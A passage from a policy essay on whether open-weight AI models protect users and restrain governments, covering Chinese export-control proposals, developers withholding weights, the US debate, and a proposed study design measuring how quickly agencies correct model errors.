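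Open weights only partly protect users from losing access to a model. Most companies that use open models reach them through hosts, and a government could order the hosts in its own country to stop serving a model. Customers would then have to find a host abroad or buy machines to run it themselves. Users of closed models also have some protection, because they can switch to a rival's model the same day if they don't mind different answers.

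A more serious difficulty is that this insurance belongs to whoever holds the copy, which in the foreign tribunal example is the agency. If the agency were abusing claimants, having the weights on its own servers would protect it from the only outsider that could otherwise cut it off, a supplier or the supplier's government. That outside power is a poor safeguard for citizens, since a foreign government would use it for its own reasons, but it still limits their rulers, and open weights remove that limit.

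### When developers stop publishing

Meta learned in 2023 that it couldn't recall copied weights. It offered its first Llama model to approved researchers on 24 February, and by 3 March the weights had leaked. Meta tried at first to have them taken down, but in July it published the next version itself. Developers can still decide whether to publish future models. OpenAI released its first language model openly but closed its models from GPT-3 onwards (Björkegren 2026, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*). It later published some open-weight models alongside its main ones.

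Many of the strongest open models now come from China, so the decisions of a few Chinese companies and their government affect everyone else. In October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed new export controls. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, reports that the draft covers 23 AI-related technologies. It would apply to large models that meet thresholds such as 10²⁶ operations in training, two trillion weights or a world top-ten place on relevant leaderboards. If meeting one threshold is enough, the next Kimi model of K3's size would need permission to be exported.

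The details favour people who use a model through its developer's service over people who run their own copy. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and paid interfaces, and weights that are already public would be exempt. But transferring new weights might need a licence, and a foreign tribunal or charity cannot run a new model without the developer's help unless it has the weights. The Commerce Ministry promised to clear open-source technology immediately on filing, but Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told the *South China Morning Post* that it was unclear what this would mean in practice.

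The consultation ended on 15 November. Two days later, Ding and Anderson still described the rules as a draft in Bloomberg, but Chinese developers had already changed what they released.

- Alibaba unveiled the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without its weights, so users could not download and alter the full version.
- Tencent reduced the ability of its Hy4 model to carry out cyberattacks before publishing it.
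- Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Ding and Anderson connect these moves with the government's proposal. They also mention a strong reason for caution unrelated to trade. Researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Alibaba may also have had commercial motives, since a company that keeps its best model closed can charge for every use of it.

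Alibaba's decision matters because Qwen had been among the most downloaded open model families in the world. Everyone who built on earlier versions can keep using them, but those versions will fall further behind the best models. This is tolerable for a model that decides appeals, since a good model from this year will still be able to read a medical report next year. But anyone who wanted open weights to match the best systems of a government or a large company would have lost a major supplier.

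American arguments about open weights mostly concern other dangers, and some people want to restrict release. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said he expected it to become obvious that publishing powerful AI was unwise, and the Biden administration asked companies to keep their weights secure. Björkegren also mentions proposals to ban publishing the weights of sufficiently powerful models.

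Others treat openness as a national asset, as the White House did in its 2025 AI Action Plan. Nvidia, which sells chips for running models, formed a coalition in March 2026 to build open frontier models. In July it announced an alliance whose members say people who defend computer networks need AI they can inspect and run themselves. The suspension of Fable gave this side a new argument, reported by NDTV Profit, that American restrictions on American models give Chinese open-source developers time to catch up.

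Each camp is right about something, but they mainly argue about hackers, terrorists, market share and China, and far less often about protecting American citizens from their own government. A policy could address the first four concerns and still do nothing for the claimant, because an open model built in America to compete with Chinese ones might not be the model that decides her appeal.

### Evidence that openness restrains a ruler

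Most of the existing evidence concerns companies that sell AI. Björkegren cites research on one marketplace where the shares of open and closed models move with their relative prices and abilities, which suggests that the two compete. He also cites estimates that people can use open models for 70 to 90 per cent less than equally capable closed ones. A seller who raises prices too far therefore risks losing customers to open models.

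Competition can't restrain a tribunal agency in this way, and it doesn't restrain every company either. Traders stay on an online marketplace that uses a model to suspend traders because the buyers are there, and a copy of the model wouldn't give a trader access to those buyers. Figures for downloads, tokens and revenue would look the same if the agency or the marketplace started to treat people badly.

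To show that open weights restrain a ruler, researchers would need evidence that the ruler behaves differently because outsiders hold a copy. The simplest record is a list of errors that people found by running the published model, with the dates when someone reported each error and the agency corrected it. Researchers could then compare how long corrections took with how long they took at agencies whose models are secret.

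Comparing countries would be misleading, since governments that publish their models are probably the ones that already listen to complaints. A better study would have one country publish its regions' models at different times, in random order, and compare regions that had published with regions still waiting. Suppose agencies with secret models correct 30 per cent of reported errors within three months, and agencies with published models correct 50 per cent. The study would need about 90 errors in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. In practice it would need more errors, from many agencies, because errors from the same agency tend to be similar.

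The comparison should include a third set of regions that keep their weights secret but give independent auditors full access. If these regions corrected errors as quickly as those that published their weights, the speed would be due to inspection, and publication would have added little.

A charity can find errors in an agency's model by testing an unaltered copy, so such findings don't show that the freedom to fork spreads power. Better evidence would be a court or parliament ordering the agency to adopt someone's corrected version, or the agency backing down because such a version existed.

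Fogel thinks the most important effect in software is that leaders compromise before anyone leaves, but this is also the hardest effect to observe. Officials may drop a harsh instruction because they know outsiders would find it. No error then reaches the list, and the agency appears never to have considered the instruction. Internal papers might reveal it if freedom-of-information laws or a later inquiry made them public. A court case could force a company that suspends traders to release similar papers.

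Researchers would also have to ask who benefited. If only claimants with a charity's support won more appeals after the weights were published, publication would have done little for everyone else.

No government appears to let an open-weight model decide appeals yet, so nobody can collect data on whether publishing the model speeds up the correction of errors. A country that wanted to try could log reported errors and corrections before publishing anything, then publish the models in some regions before others. If regions with published models took as long to correct known errors as regions without them, publication would have helped people find mistakes without giving them any power over the agency.
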